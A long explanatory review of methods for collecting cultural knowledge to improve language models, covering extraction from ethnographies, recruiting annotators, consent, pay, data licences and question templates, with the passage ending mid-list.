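Ethnographies, the detailed accounts that anthropologists write after fieldwork in a community, can describe groups that barely appear online. They are also long, so researchers may want a model to extract the facts. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 567 excerpts about rituals in 73 cultures. The models had to code 121 features, such as whether the ritual was a funeral, whether people danced and how strong their emotions were.

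The researchers compared the results with expert coding using the F1 score, which combines the share of reported features that were present with the share of present features that the model found. A perfect score is 1. The best score was 0.41 on the main set of 115 features and 0.54 on six features about acting in unison, such as singing together.

The task is hard for people too. On those six features, pairs of human coders had an average kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The models tended to do worse where the humans disagreed. A single expert coded nearly all of the main set, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings. The models also received no worked examples, and newer models may score much higher.

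The pattern of errors is a better guide than the overall scores to what models can extract from existing texts. The best models scored above 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual and on movement, which ethnographers usually state outright. They scored below 0.30 on features that need interpretation, such as psychological discomfort. Longer excerpts led them to report more features that were not in the text. A model could probably extract the fact that the food at a *beseprah* lies on a cloth, but a Kutai reader should judge an account of what the meal means.

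Web search did not make up for a missing text. One model received only the ritual's name and the publication details, and had to search online for the rest. It did no better than the others overall, and it did significantly better on European rituals than on those from anywhere else.

### Combining the sources

*CultureMINE* found that cultural datasets rarely come from a single method. People typically write or check material based on books and websites, or a model generates material with some human input. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* went further, combining Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, with a model and community contributions in one dataset, SCALE.

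| Source | Scope | Method | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 29 countries, seven topics | Software followed links between entries, such as "instance of: dish" | Named items that are already well documented |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29 countries, seven topics | Researchers asked ten times for 30 items that were not yet on the list | Up to 300 candidates per country and topic |
| Community members | Nine countries, three topics | Members contributed items themselves | Roughly 200 new items per topic |

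The paper does not break the total down by source, so each source's share is unknown. Landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of the data, which reflects what databases contain rather than what matters most to people. Community members supplied items missing from the two cheaper sources, though a current model might have found some of them.

Local annotators checked only the 30% of Gemini's candidates that were least popular in web searches, to save money. Three people judged each item, and one "yes" was enough to accept it. This rule keeps regional customs that two of the three may never have heard of, but it lets mistakes through. If each person wrongly accepted an invented item 10% of the time, independently of the others, the item would have a 27% chance of being accepted (1 − 0.9³).

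SCALE consists of names labelled by country, and it assigns each country one main language, which for Nigeria is English. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a source on clothing, food, buildings, art, events and sport, but not on norms, values or beliefs. Such a dataset could include the name *beseprah* but not the rule about who eats first.

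Databases can still supply a lot of material about named things. In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) used Wikidata to generate 22 million questions and answers about images, covering 42 countries. A model trained on them beat earlier open models by an average of 5.0% on cultural benchmarks. It makes sense to use databases to identify dishes, garments and landmarks, and to save the community's time for describing how people use these things.

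### Deciding what to ask people

Extraction saves time only if people can check the results faster than they could write the same knowledge themselves. That depends on how many entries are usable, meaning correct, specific to the group and missing from the model that the project wants to improve:

checks per usable entry = 1 ÷ share of entries that are usable

Raters judged 40% of GPT-4o's English statements about Indonesia to be specific to the country, so at most 40% were usable, and finding each usable one would take at least 2.5 checks on average. If a check takes one minute and writing an entry takes five, extraction could save time. With the Arabic statements about Egypt, finding a usable one would take at least 7.5 checks, so at the same speeds asking people directly would be quicker. Checking about fifty entries first gives a rough estimate of the share that is usable.

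The list of topics should come from the community, because the amount of text on a subject does not show how much it matters to members. For each question, the project can then search in the local language, the national language and English, and include journals and ethnographies as well as the web, which Ziems and colleagues also used to test their annotators' answers. What is left to ask depends on what turns up:

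- If a text by members of the community answers the question for the right group and place, ask one or two other members to confirm it.
- If the only accounts are old, national or by outsiders, show them to members and ask what is wrong, who follows the custom today and on what occasions.
- If the sources conflict or there are none, ask the question from scratch. Do the same for what a custom means to the people who practise it, even when an outsider has already written about it.

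## Choosing the groups and recruiting annotators

A project needs people to answer the questions that existing texts leave open, so it has to decide which groups to describe and then find their members. The choice of groups and the method of recruitment constrain each other. If a project sets out to describe the Kutai but recruits on a website where no Kutai people work, it will end up describing whoever is available in East Kalimantan.

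### Whether a country can stand for a culture

Critics complain that researchers leave "culture" undefined and use nationality instead. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) reviewed 90 papers and found that none tried to define culture explicitly. The papers relied on proxies that are easier to record, such as country or language. *CultureMINE* finds that makers of cultural datasets still rely more on coarse proxies than on social science frameworks.

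AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) add an objection from anthropology in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*. Colonisation, migration and politics produced national borders, so there is no reason to expect customs to stop at them. In a table of 21 benchmarks (given as 20 in the text), they mark six for treating nations as cultures, but 16 for treating a few annotators as representatives of a group and 20 for drawing on online platforms with unrepresentative users. They picked the benchmarks by hand, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, replacing "Indonesian" with a better label would not fix the other two problems.

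One practical reason to group people by country is that country is often the only label available. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) uses country for this reason, while acknowledging that it hides diversity within countries. *InsideOut* (2025) defends the choice by citing earlier studies that did the same. This is a weak defence, because datasets with country labels make it easier for later studies to use them.

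A better argument is that the country does carry information. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked people in five countries whether someone in a story should follow a local norm or a personal preference. The country where the story was set influenced their answers most. However, people agreed with each other least when judging stories set in their own country. The stories stated the norm, so people disagreed about whether to follow it, and they might agree more on what the norm is.

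If a project must use a proxy, it should at least state which one. *CuBEs* (2026) uses country and lists the differences this hides, including class, gender, religion and ethnicity. *Jury Duty* (2026) is more exact. It uses "American" and "mainland Chinese" only as names for two pools of five annotators and makes no claim about the nations. An annotation project could be as exact by writing "reported by two people in Samarinda who call themselves Malay" instead of "Indonesians believe". It can still record the country, which AlKhamissi and colleagues accept as one layer among several.

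### What narrower labels hide

Groups can be defined by province instead of by country. Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024), in *IndoCulture*, had residents of eleven Indonesian provinces write questions about local customs. Of these questions, 76% concerned something specific to the province, ranging from 58% in West Java to 90% in South Sulawesi. The researchers had asked for local material, so the 76% is not an estimate of how many Indonesian customs are provincial. GPT-4's scores are clearer evidence of differences that a national average would hide. On the province-specific questions, it scored 89.4% for Bali but only 63.4% for East Java. A current model would probably do better on both.

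*Common to Whom?* measured variation more directly by putting the same 611 questions to five people in each of five regions of India. A region had an answer if at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and they gave the same answer to 52 of these, or 39.4%. The comparison was strict, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers to a question about festive fabrics.

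People within the same region also often disagreed. Across 611 questions and five regions, annotators from the same region agreed on an answer in 1,630 of 3,055 cases (53%). Some of the disagreement may be about wording or about questions with several good answers. Some may also be due to chance. If three-quarters of a region's people would give the same answer, five chosen at random would still miss the four-in-five threshold 37% of the time.

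Grouping people by language can hide regional differences, just as grouping them by country can. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on Chinese expressions from five places. The models averaged 60.9% on the questions from Taiwan and 31.5% on those from Singapore. People scored 83.4% and 79.5%, so the Singaporean questions were only slightly harder for them. These places have separate governments and school systems, so the gap may be larger than it would be between provinces of a single country.

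Ethnic labels vary in breadth. "Dayak" covers many peoples of Borneo, while "Kutai" is much narrower. Religion can also divide an ethnic group. A Javanese Muslim and a Javanese Christian may speak the same language at home but give presents at different feasts. Using religion as the main label also creates a problem, because it groups Javanese Muslims with Nigerian Muslims.

Annotators' ages matter where customs are changing. In the study by Ziems and colleagues, a model suggested to an annotator that professional services now often arrange *hantaran*, the gift parcels at Indonesian weddings. If that is right, a bride and her grandmother could give quite different but accurate descriptions of the preparations.

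The best way to group annotators depends on the subject. In India, all five regions gave the same answer to 22.6% of the questions about traffic and transport, but to only 1.8% of those about festivals and rituals. A country label may be enough for a question about tinted car windows, but the project needs to know the annotator's group, town and perhaps religion for a question about who eats first at a harvest meal.

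### Who counts as a member

Projects usually set a residence rule for annotators. Koto and colleagues chose people who had lived in the province for at least ten years. *Common to Whom?* required annotators to have spent most of their lives in the region, and Ziems and colleagues asked for adults who had grown up in the local culture.

Different people qualify under each rule. Someone who moved to Tenggarong at 25 and is now 36 meets the ten-year rule but neither of the others. Someone who grew up there, left for Jakarta at 18 and is now 40 meets only the rule about growing up. A 30-year-old who has never left Tenggarong meets all three, but may come from a Javanese family that has never held a *beseprah*. Residence alone does not show which ethnic group someone belongs to, so the project also has to ask people how they describe their ethnicity.

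Current residents are the safer choice for describing customs as people practise them now. People who have moved away are often easier to reach online, and they may notice things that residents take for granted. But their knowledge may date from when they left, and families adapt customs to a new place. It makes sense to include their annotations under a separate label, and to recruit them first if the model is meant to serve people like them.

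A yes-or-no rule also discards information. It is more useful to record where each annotator has lived and at what ages, the languages spoken at home, the decade of birth and, if the person is willing, religion. Other researchers can then apply their own rules. In a small group these details may identify someone, so the project has to agree with annotators on what it will publish. Zheng and colleagues published only each annotator's region and pay.

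Most projects also test whether applicants can do the work. Koto and colleagues asked 58 applicants to write sample questions and chose 22. Ziems and colleagues gave recruits up to five trial rounds of 15 minutes, with feedback on each. Such tests favour people who write well. An elder who has led dozens of weddings might fail one, so a project could let a younger relative do the typing and record both as contributors.

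### Where to find annotators

| Route | Who is easy to reach | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance platforms, such as Upwork | Working adults with a good connection, experience of online tasks and usually some English | Most elders, people offline, newcomers without ratings |
| Survey panels, such as Prolific | People who often take online surveys, in large numbers and at short notice | Rural residents, people without the panel's working language, groups with few or no panel members |
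| Universities | Students and graduates who can follow long instructions | Older people and those who left school early |
| Community organisations | Elders, ritual specialists and speakers of the local language, including people offline if someone can visit them | Members who do not belong to the organisation or who disagree with its leaders |

Ziems and colleagues recruited all their annotators on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They hired only people with a job success score of at least 90%, and filtered for skills such as data entry, writing and cultural studies. They acknowledge that this limited them to people with reliable internet access and enough English to communicate. The Indonesian annotators worked in Indonesian, so the need for English excluded people who could have done the task without it. *Common to Whom?* used Prolific, a website that recruits people for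 surveys, and acknowledges a similar bias towards Indians who speak English and are online.

Recruiting people directly does not remove the problem. The 22 people Koto and colleagues chose were all between 21 and 35, and 19 had a degree. Their assigned topics included funerals, inheritance and pregnancy customs. A 24-year-old may have attended several funerals but never arranged one, and may not know which steps older relatives handled.

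Community organisations are the best way to reach people whom websites miss, such as an elder who speaks only Kutai. An organisation can also run the work itself, as Vavanagi, the community-run platform for the Hula language, shows. But organisations have their own views. A project that recruited through the Sultan's court in Kutai Kartanegara would probably collect the official account of *beseprah* and less from the people in Muara Pahu who object to parts of the ritual.

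None of these studies recruited the same group in two different ways, so they do not show how much the recruitment method changes the answers. A project can get a rough idea by recording how it recruited each annotator and putting about twenty of the same questions to a few people recruited another way. If graduates in the city and elders in the village give the same answers about food but different ones about inheritance, the project needs more elders for the questions about inheritance.

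### Counting one real pool

Ziems and colleagues recruited 19 Indonesians and 9 Nigerians, aiming for a rough balance across provinces and states. By their count, the Indonesians came from 13 ethnolinguistic groups in 12 provinces, and the Nigerians from seven groups in five states. Their table of annotators, however, contains only 12 Indonesian group names:

| Annotators in the group | Indonesia | Nigeria |
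|---|---|---|
| 4 | Javanese | – |
| 3 | – | Yoruba |
| 2 | Acehnese, Balinese, Bugis, Malay | – |
| 1 | Banjarese, Bantenese, Dayak, Indramayu, Minangkabau, Sasak, Sundanese | Abawa, Egba, Ekid, Igbo, Ijebu, Remo |

Seven of the 12 Indonesian groups and six of the seven Nigerian groups have one annotator each. On average, Indonesian annotators each wrote about 31 answers with the study's tool and Nigerian annotators about 58, so a group with one annotator has a few dozen answers.

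The Nigerian pool was also less varied than the number of groups suggests. The Egba, Ijebu and Remo are usually counted as branches of the Yoruba, which would make six of the nine annotators Yoruba. The table lists no Hausa annotators, although the Hausa are one of the country's largest groups. The Indonesian pool had nobody from Papua or Maluku.

The place names also need checking. The table lists South Tangerang in West Java for one annotator and, under its Indonesian name, in Banten for another. It also lists Jakarta under West Java, although Jakarta is a separate province-level region, and Ibadan under Ogun State, although Ibadan is the capital of Oyo State. These errors are small, but they would affect any comparison of provinces that uses the data.

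The table lists no Kutai annotators. The answer about *baseprah* may have come from one of the two annotators in East Kalimantan, both listed as Malay. If so, someone searching the data for Kutai customs would miss that answer.

A lopsided pool of annotators matters less for the study's main purpose, which was to compare ways of asking. The same people worked under each method, so the imbalance does not by itself favour one of them. It matters much more to anyone who wants to treat the answers as a description of the Sasak or the Igbo, and Ziems and colleagues warn that the data may not fully represent each group.

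### How many people each group needs

Suppose the only Minangkabau annotator, who lives in Padang, reports that wedding guests bring a certain dish. Perhaps all Minangkabau do this, or only people in Padang, or only the annotator's relatives. The annotator would give the same answer in each case, so researchers cannot tell which is true from that answer or by asking the same person more questions.

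A second annotator helps a little. Koto and colleagues had the two workers from each province answer each other's questions and discarded any answered wrongly, which cut the set from 3,162 questions to 2,801. This will have removed mistakes, but it may also have removed questions about real customs in one district that the worker from another district had never heard of.

To find out how common a custom is, the project has to ask more people whether they follow it, leaving out the person who proposed it. The table gives the share of the whole group that could plausibly follow the custom, using an exact 95% confidence interval:

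| People asked | People who follow the custom | Plausible share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3–100% |
| 3 | 3 | 29–100% |
| 10 | 8 | 44–97% |
| 30 | 24 | 61–92% |

Asking three unrelated people about a custom can reveal that it is only a family habit. If only 10% of households follow the custom, the chance that all three people follow it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. However, agreement among three people does not show that most of the group follows the custom.

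Ten people can show this if at least nine of them agree. Eight is not quite enough, but nine gives a range of 55% to almost 100%.

Thirty people are enough for a reasonable estimate for the group. The project could also compare fifteen older members with fifteen younger ones, but only a very large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

These ranges assume that the project picks people at random from the whole group, but none of the recruitment routes does this. Thirty freelancers in Padang give a good estimate for freelancers there, but not necessarily for the whole group. Two cousins provide little more information than one person. If the budget allows only ten people, it is better to choose them from several towns, ages and families than to take the first ten applicants.

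With 19 annotators, a project could cover 19 groups with one person each, or six groups with three each. One person per group is a reasonable way to look for gaps in a model's knowledge, but a poor basis for training a model to tell users what a group such as the Minangkabau does.

As a compromise that takes less time, a project can have a few people write entries and others judge them. If writing an entry takes five minutes and judging one takes one minute, an entry with one writer and nine judges takes 14 minutes of work, compared with 50 if all ten people write their own. If a group is too small or too hard to reach for the project to recruit even three people, it can still keep the entry as long as the label says how many people reported it, such as "reported by one person in Padang".

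## Agreeing on consent, pay and ownership

Once a project has found its annotators, it has to agree with them on what it may collect, what it will pay and who will control the result. The project can raise the pay later, but some of the other terms are hard to correct once people have downloaded the dataset, because it can't recall their copies.

### Who can consent

Researchers usually ask each person for consent separately. Everyone who took part in the focus groups and surveys for *TALES*, the study of AI-generated stories about Indian life, gave written consent. Individual consent is enough when someone gives an opinion of a story, but it may not be when an annotator describes a ritual that belongs to a whole clan, some of whose members would object to its publication.

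In *Reclaiming the future*, a New Zealand article from The Spinoff, one Māori interviewee calls individual ownership of data a Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea, because many people share the knowledge about a family or tribe. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron, 2024) argues that Indigenous peoples should be treated as rights-holders in decisions about data, rather than as stakeholders. A project can consult stakeholders and then overrule them, but it needs permission from rights-holders.

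It is often unclear who could give that permission. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) explains that Māori have been able to assert collective rights because an 1840 treaty upholds their authority over their treasures, most Māori record a tribe in the census, and the tribes have considerable political and economic power. The Javanese number around a hundred million and have no body that could consent for them all. The Kutai have a Sultan's court, but its approval would not settle the matter for the dissenters in Muara Pahu.

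A workable rule is to match the consent to the subject:

- If people follow a custom in front of strangers, such as a meal on a public street, the annotator's own consent is enough.
- If a custom takes place within a family or a ritual group, also ask the people responsible for it.
- If members say that only certain people may know something, leave it out.

Many Māori regard *whakapapa* as sacred. The term covers ancestry, DNA and the traditional knowledge that connects people to mountains, rivers and living things. Kukutai describes a platform from the Māori company Āhau that lets families record such knowledge in encrypted form on their own devices or their kinship group's computer, with no copy kept by the company. A community can therefore preserve restricted knowledge without giving it to an annotation project.

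A project that looks for gaps in a model's knowledge is more likely than a general survey to run into restricted knowledge, since some customs are missing from the web because people have kept them off it. The project should explain this to annotators before asking the first question. Once someone types a secret into an annotation tool, the project has it, and so does the model's provider if the tool sends drafts to a commercial model.

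### Whether people can withdraw

Withdrawal is simplest when the knowledge stays outside the model. For *Collective Narrative Grounding*, Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker (2026) held workshops at which 24 people in Atlanta told stories about local places. The researchers transcribed the stories, split them into short units and took these back to community members to check. Those members could withdraw or redact the material at any time. The proposed system would supply the stories to the model by retrieval, and members could use a dashboard to dispute a story, or retire it so that the model no longer receives it.

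Fine-tuning makes withdrawal harder, because deleting an entry from the dataset does not remove its effect on the model's weights. The surest remedy is to return to the model as it was before fine-tuning and train it again without the entry. A project could do this with its own small model, but it could not make a company retrain a commercial model that had the dataset in its pretraining data. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods intended to remove particular material from a trained model, but it is difficult to confirm that nothing remains.

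A consent form that promises withdrawal "at any time" is misleading if the project plans to publish the data. The form could more accurately promise to delete entries on request until a stated release date and to remove them from later versions after that, while explaining that the project cannot control copies others have made. Annotators could have a few weeks before the release to reread their entries. The form should also specify what happens when two people report the same custom and only one of them withdraws.

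### What to pay

Ziems and colleagues paid 20 US dollars an hour. *TALES* paid annotators 1,000 rupees for two hours and gave each focus-group participant a 500-rupee gift card for a one-hour discussion. The table compares these rates with legal minimum wages, assuming a 173-hour working month or an eight-hour day.

| Study and country | Hourly pay | Minimum wage | Pay ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
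| Ziems and colleagues, Nigeria | $20 | 70,000 naira a month (national, 2024), about $0.30 an hour | About 70 |
| Ziems and colleagues, Indonesia | $20 | 5.4 million rupiah a month (Jakarta, 2025), about $1.90 an hour | About 10 |
| *TALES*, India | 500 rupees | 178 rupees a day (national floor, 2019), about 22 rupees an hour | About 22 |

All three rates are generous by this standard, but the standard is low. Many annotators are graduates, and Indian states often set minimum wages well above the national floor. A better comparison is what the annotator would charge for similar work, such as translation.

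High pay also affects consent. Someone who earns several days' wages in an hour may answer a question they would rather skip, such as one about a funeral rite. The project can let annotators skip any subject without losing pay, and tell them so before they start. This is a better solution than cutting the rate.

Projects must also choose between paying by the hour and paying per entry. Hourly pay gives people time to check an entry with a relative, but it also rewards slow work and requires the project to track hours. Paying per entry avoids both problems but encourages people to rush.

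Bonuses for exposing a gap in the model are riskier. At $20 an hour and five minutes an entry, an annotator earns about $1.67 per entry. A $1 bonus for each custom the model doesn't know would raise that by 60%, and an invented custom would nearly always qualify. If a second member had to confirm each entry, annotators would lose money by reporting real customs that few people know. Paying by the hour is safer, with any bonus tied to something unrelated to content, such as completing all the sessions. Training and trial rounds are work too, and paying for the five 15-minute trials that Ziems and colleagues allowed would cost $25 at their rate.

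Wages also go only to the person who types. If a young man writes down what his grandmother told him about weddings, she may get nothing. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, describes the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, a form that records each contributor's role and percentage share. A project could use a similar form to divide both credit and money.

### Principles and licences

The best-known statement of what communities are owed is the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to reuse but does not address who benefits. CARE stands for:

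- **Collective benefit:** the community as a whole should gain from the data. In annotation, this means something beyond individual wages.
- **Authority to control:** Indigenous peoples decide how others collect and use data about them.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data have to show how their work supports the community, for example by training members to run the project.
- **Ethics:** the community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including later uses that nobody planned.

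In *CARE Statement for Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, Leonard, Russo and colleagues (2023) presented the CARE principles to the United Nations consultation on its Global Digital Compact. These principles do not bind a company that downloads a file, so a project also needs a contract or a licence that does.

A licence permits something that would otherwise be unlawful, so the licensor must already hold a legal right. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, list several possible sources of that right, including copyright, data protection law, contracts and confidentiality. Copyright protects customs only weakly. It can cover the words of an entry, but anyone who reads that elders eat first at *beseprah* may restate that fact. Kukutai calls the lack of enforceable rights in collectively owned knowledge a formidable barrier.

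The tools available to a community differ most in what it can enforce:

| Tool | What users may do | What the community can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| CC0, from Creative Commons | Anything, without giving credit or paying | Almost nothing, because the owner has waived its rights as far as the law allows |
| Nwulite Obodo licence (NOODL) | Use and adapt the data if they give credit and share the results on the same terms; users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit | The licence terms, if it discovers a breach |
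| Kaitiakitanga licence for Te Hiku Media's language tools | Use the tools, but not for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building Māori text collections | A signed agreement, and access to the tools |
| Traditional Knowledge labels | Whatever the law already allows; the labels state the community's own rules | Nothing in law |

Te Hiku Media is a charity that Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand set up more than 30 years ago. According to The Spinoff, Te Hiku trained its models on about 1,000 hours of recordings that people contributed with full consent and still own. Other developers have to sign a binding agreement before they can use some of Te Hiku's tools through an API, which lets one program use another over the internet. This is the strongest protection in the table, mainly because Te Hiku never has to hand over the data. A research group that wants others to download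 its dataset cannot use the same arrangement.

Okorie and Omino designed the NOODL licence in 2024 for downloadable datasets. Users in developing countries, which the licence defines as any the World Bank does not class as high-income, get terms like those of an ordinary open licence. Users elsewhere must first provide whatever benefit the data provider asks for, such as money, computing power or a joint project.

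NOODL's terms depend on the user's country, so, like a national label on a custom, they overlook differences within a country. If a Kutai group adopted NOODL, a large company in Jakarta would owe the group nothing extra. Tarkowski notes that Chinese companies are exempt too. The Esethu licence from Lelapa AI, an African research lab, instead separates use in Africa from use anywhere else.

The rule on commercial use is also unclear. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside those countries, but Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the licence. A project should resolve this with a lawyer before it tells annotators what NOODL prevents.

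Enforcement is the larger problem. Okorie and Omino concede that the owners of a public dataset may not be able to trace people who break its terms, and want governments to set a standard for AI developers. In April 2026, the only dataset Tarkowski knew of under the NOODL licence was a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. So there is little evidence yet on whether the licence benefits communities.

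### Open release or community control

Okorie and Omino illustrate the danger of open release with an invented story based on conversations with African researchers. Four friends and their collaborators build a dataset for 20 African languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global company uses it to make a translation tool that local schools and start-ups can't afford. The story shows how the harm could happen, but not how often it does. The worry is common, and participants in the discussions behind Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* said that the organisation's own most permissive licences sometimes enable extraction.

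The case for openness is still strong, because other researchers can check an open dataset, correct it and combine it with others, and a small university team can use it without negotiating. Masakhane, a group of researchers working on African languages, has released several datasets that anyone may use if they credit the source. Each new licence with its own conditions makes datasets harder to combine, as Okorie and Omino acknowledge. Researchers often have no choice of licence, because funders typically require CC0. Okorie wants funders to let each project choose its own.

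**If a community wants the major commercial chatbots to describe its customs accurately, the companies that make them need the data.** A licence that excludes these companies protects the community's bargaining power, but a Kutai teenager who asks a chatbot about communal meals will still get an answer about the Javanese *slametan*. A community that wants its own tool, such as an archive or a tutor for its children, loses much less by restricting access.

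The goal should therefore come before the licence. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI) takes this approach in the framework it released in July 2026. *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* describes it as a way for communities to find out how well AI represents their language, choose an aim and work out what data they need. The aim could be to make the language searchable online, build translation tools or support more advanced AI. CODI warns that a model can translate a language without representing its speakers' culture, and asks for community governance alongside technical readiness. The framework is still a plan, and CODI says the next phase will turn it into a usable toolkit.

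A project can set different access rules for different parts of its data. It could publish entries about customs that are already public, require an application for the rest, and hold back some questions for testing so that they do not leak into training data. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets, already lets data holders record who requests access.

A data commons lets the community set and manage the conditions of access. UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, held a meeting about Indigenous data commons in New York on 22 September 2026. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions that UNESCO published on 21 October call for Indigenous peoples to have real decision-making power from the earliest stages of a system's design, rather than only being included in its data. The conclusions are not binding,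 and AIthropology Lab questions a technology company's role in convening the discussion.

Demand for help far exceeds supply. The GovLab (2026) received 180 applications from Indigenous-led teams in more than 50 countries for a training programme on building such commons. The programme has room for five or six teams, about 3% of applicants. It offers six months of online training and mentoring, but it will not pay for years of reviewing access requests.

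Even the word "commons" is contested. IC4ML, a media literacy organisation, reports that Indigenous scholars object that many supposedly common spaces are stolen Indigenous land. *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a summary by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues of a discussion among Indigenous experts, reports a related concern that a single governance model for everyone would become a tool for top-down pressure.

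### When participation is extraction

Some critics think that participation can itself be a way of taking from a community. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which developers involve people in exploitative ways and present this as inclusion. It calls on developers to recognise participation as work. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) is more hopeful about participation, but warns that organisations can co-opt it and that it matters who benefits most. These criticisms could easily apply to cultural annotation, since a company could pay freelancers for a few weeks and then sell a better product in their country for years.

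People who run community data projects answer that staying out has drawbacks too. Verhulst and colleagues describe two threats from AI: that communities will be left behind, and that others will take their language and knowledge without consent or benefit. Refusing every project addresses only the second threat, and only if nobody scrapes the material anyway. Omino says that the communities she worked with want to share, but that the present form of openness harms them. This is a good answer to the claim that participation is always extractive, but a particular project may still be extractive, and the people giving this answer have interests of their own. Mozilla and Meta funded Okorie and Omino's work, and Mozilla also commissioned Tarkowski's report.

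When judging a project, it helps to ask who can refuse. Signed forms show only that people agreed. If the project dropped a topic or delayed a release because members objected, that is better evidence that they could refuse. The people who checked the Atlanta stories had real power because they could remove material, even if none of them did. A freelancer can usually turn down a job, but the project can still hire someone else to describe the same ritual.

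Members can change more of the plan when less of it has been decided before they join. If a grant has already fixed the topics, the budget and a CC0 release, a workshop can only adjust the details. In the Dholuo project, people who helped create the dataset also worked out how to share it and chose NOODL. Ziems and colleagues, however, reserved the decision about release for themselves.

Finally, the dataset may be useful for years after the wages stop, so the project should be able to name a lasting benefit for members. This could be a tool in their language at a price they can afford, a share of any income, or people with the skills to run the next project. Te Hiku does this well because it builds tools, such as a pronunciation app, for its own language community.

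A project can fall short on the last two questions without exploiting anyone. A translator who is paid well for a day's work isn't exploited just because she doesn't control the book, and paid annotation of public customs can be just as fair. The charge of exploitation is much harder to answer when a project calls its annotators partners but lets them decide nothing, or when it pays one person for knowledge that a whole community holds.

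## Asking people through questionnaires, expert authors and workshops

Methods of asking people about their culture differ mainly in how much the annotators decide. People filling in a questionnaire decide only their answers. Annotators who write their own questions also choose the subject, and workshop participants can raise subjects the researchers had not planned to discuss. Giving annotators more control makes them more likely to raise what matters to them, but it also makes the results harder to compare and check.

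### Question templates

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collected everyday knowledge from 16 countries and regions, including Indonesia, West Java and northern Nigeria. It used 500 question templates, each with a gap for the name of a place or group, so researchers could ask the same questions everywhere. At least two people from each place proposed questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers removed duplicates and any question that applied to only one country, and native speakers translated the rest.

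Five people in each place then answered each question, such as what street food people there like. They could give up to three short answers, or say that the question did not apply to their culture or had no specific answer. If someone did not know, the researchers kept asking other people until they had five valid answers or more than five people had said they did not know. Reviewers from each country then merged different wordings of the same answer and counted the votes. On average, the most common answer came from 3.16 of the five people.

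Because the questions are the same everywhere, the answers are easy to compare. But the researchers removed questions that fitted only one country, which left few that could prompt someone to mention a custom like *beseprah*. Indonesia and West Java were among the pairs with the most similar answers. For street food, both lists began with *cilok*, a chewy tapioca snack, and meatballs. People in both places may really eat the same snacks, but the questions gave West Javans few chances to say what is different about West Java.

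Some templates also make little sense in some places. When the researchers asked about the most popular indoor sport, three Ethiopians did not know, and the only two answers from northern Nigeria were football and riddles. Translation can change a question's meaning. One English template asks about a popular weekend activity for a family with a child. The Hausa version asks about *aikin gida*, which usually means housework, and three people answered "sweep". Anyone who read only the English question might mistake sweeping for a popular family pastime in northern Nigeria. To catch such mistakes, a project can have a second translator translate each question back into English without seeing the original.

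In *Macaron*, Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) gave annotators more to decide. Their 100 templates have several gaps, which the annotator chooses how to fill. One template is a question about which of four actions is taboo in a given place on a given occasion. A Kutai annotator could set this question at a *beseprah*, before the elders have begun to eat. Another template is about how many days after a death people hold a particular ritual.

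The annotator writes the question in English, with one right answer and three wrong ones, and then translates it into the local language. Under the instructions, questions should cover everyday knowledge that most local people would recognise, and avoid both stereotypes and obscure trivia. Annotators skip templates that do not apply to their culture.

The wrong answers must be plausible within the same culture. This improves on the multiple-choice version of BLEnD, which took its wrong answers from other countries. A model can pick out *beseprah* by elimination if the other options are Thanksgiving dinner and a Greek Easter lunch, but choosing it over the communal meals of Java, Bali and West Sumatra takes much more knowledge.

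Elsetohy and colleagues recruited two annotators for each of 20 countries and obtained 1,977 questions. Each question has six versions, with a multiple-choice, a true and a false version in each of two languages. Three other local people answered each multiple-choice question, and all three chose the same option 90.9% of the time. The annotators who wrote the questions earned $9 for every ten, including the translations.

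This is cheap at 90 cents a question, but both Indonesian annotators were men aged 25 to 35 with doctorates, so the questions lean towards young graduates, as IndoCulture's do.

Some templates also test more than cultural knowledge. One lists four gifts and asks how many would be suitable for a friend's wedding. Models averaged 37.5% on it, but a model that judged each gift correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows little about wedding gifts, and a project looking for gaps should ask about each gift separately.

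### Questions that annotators write

Residents of Indonesian provinces wrote the questions for IndoCulture, and OpenAI had domain experts write those for IndQA, its benchmark of Indian culture.

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CulturalBench*, had authors test their questions on a model as they wrote:

1. The author describes something from daily life, such as Singaporeans using a packet of tissues to reserve a seat.
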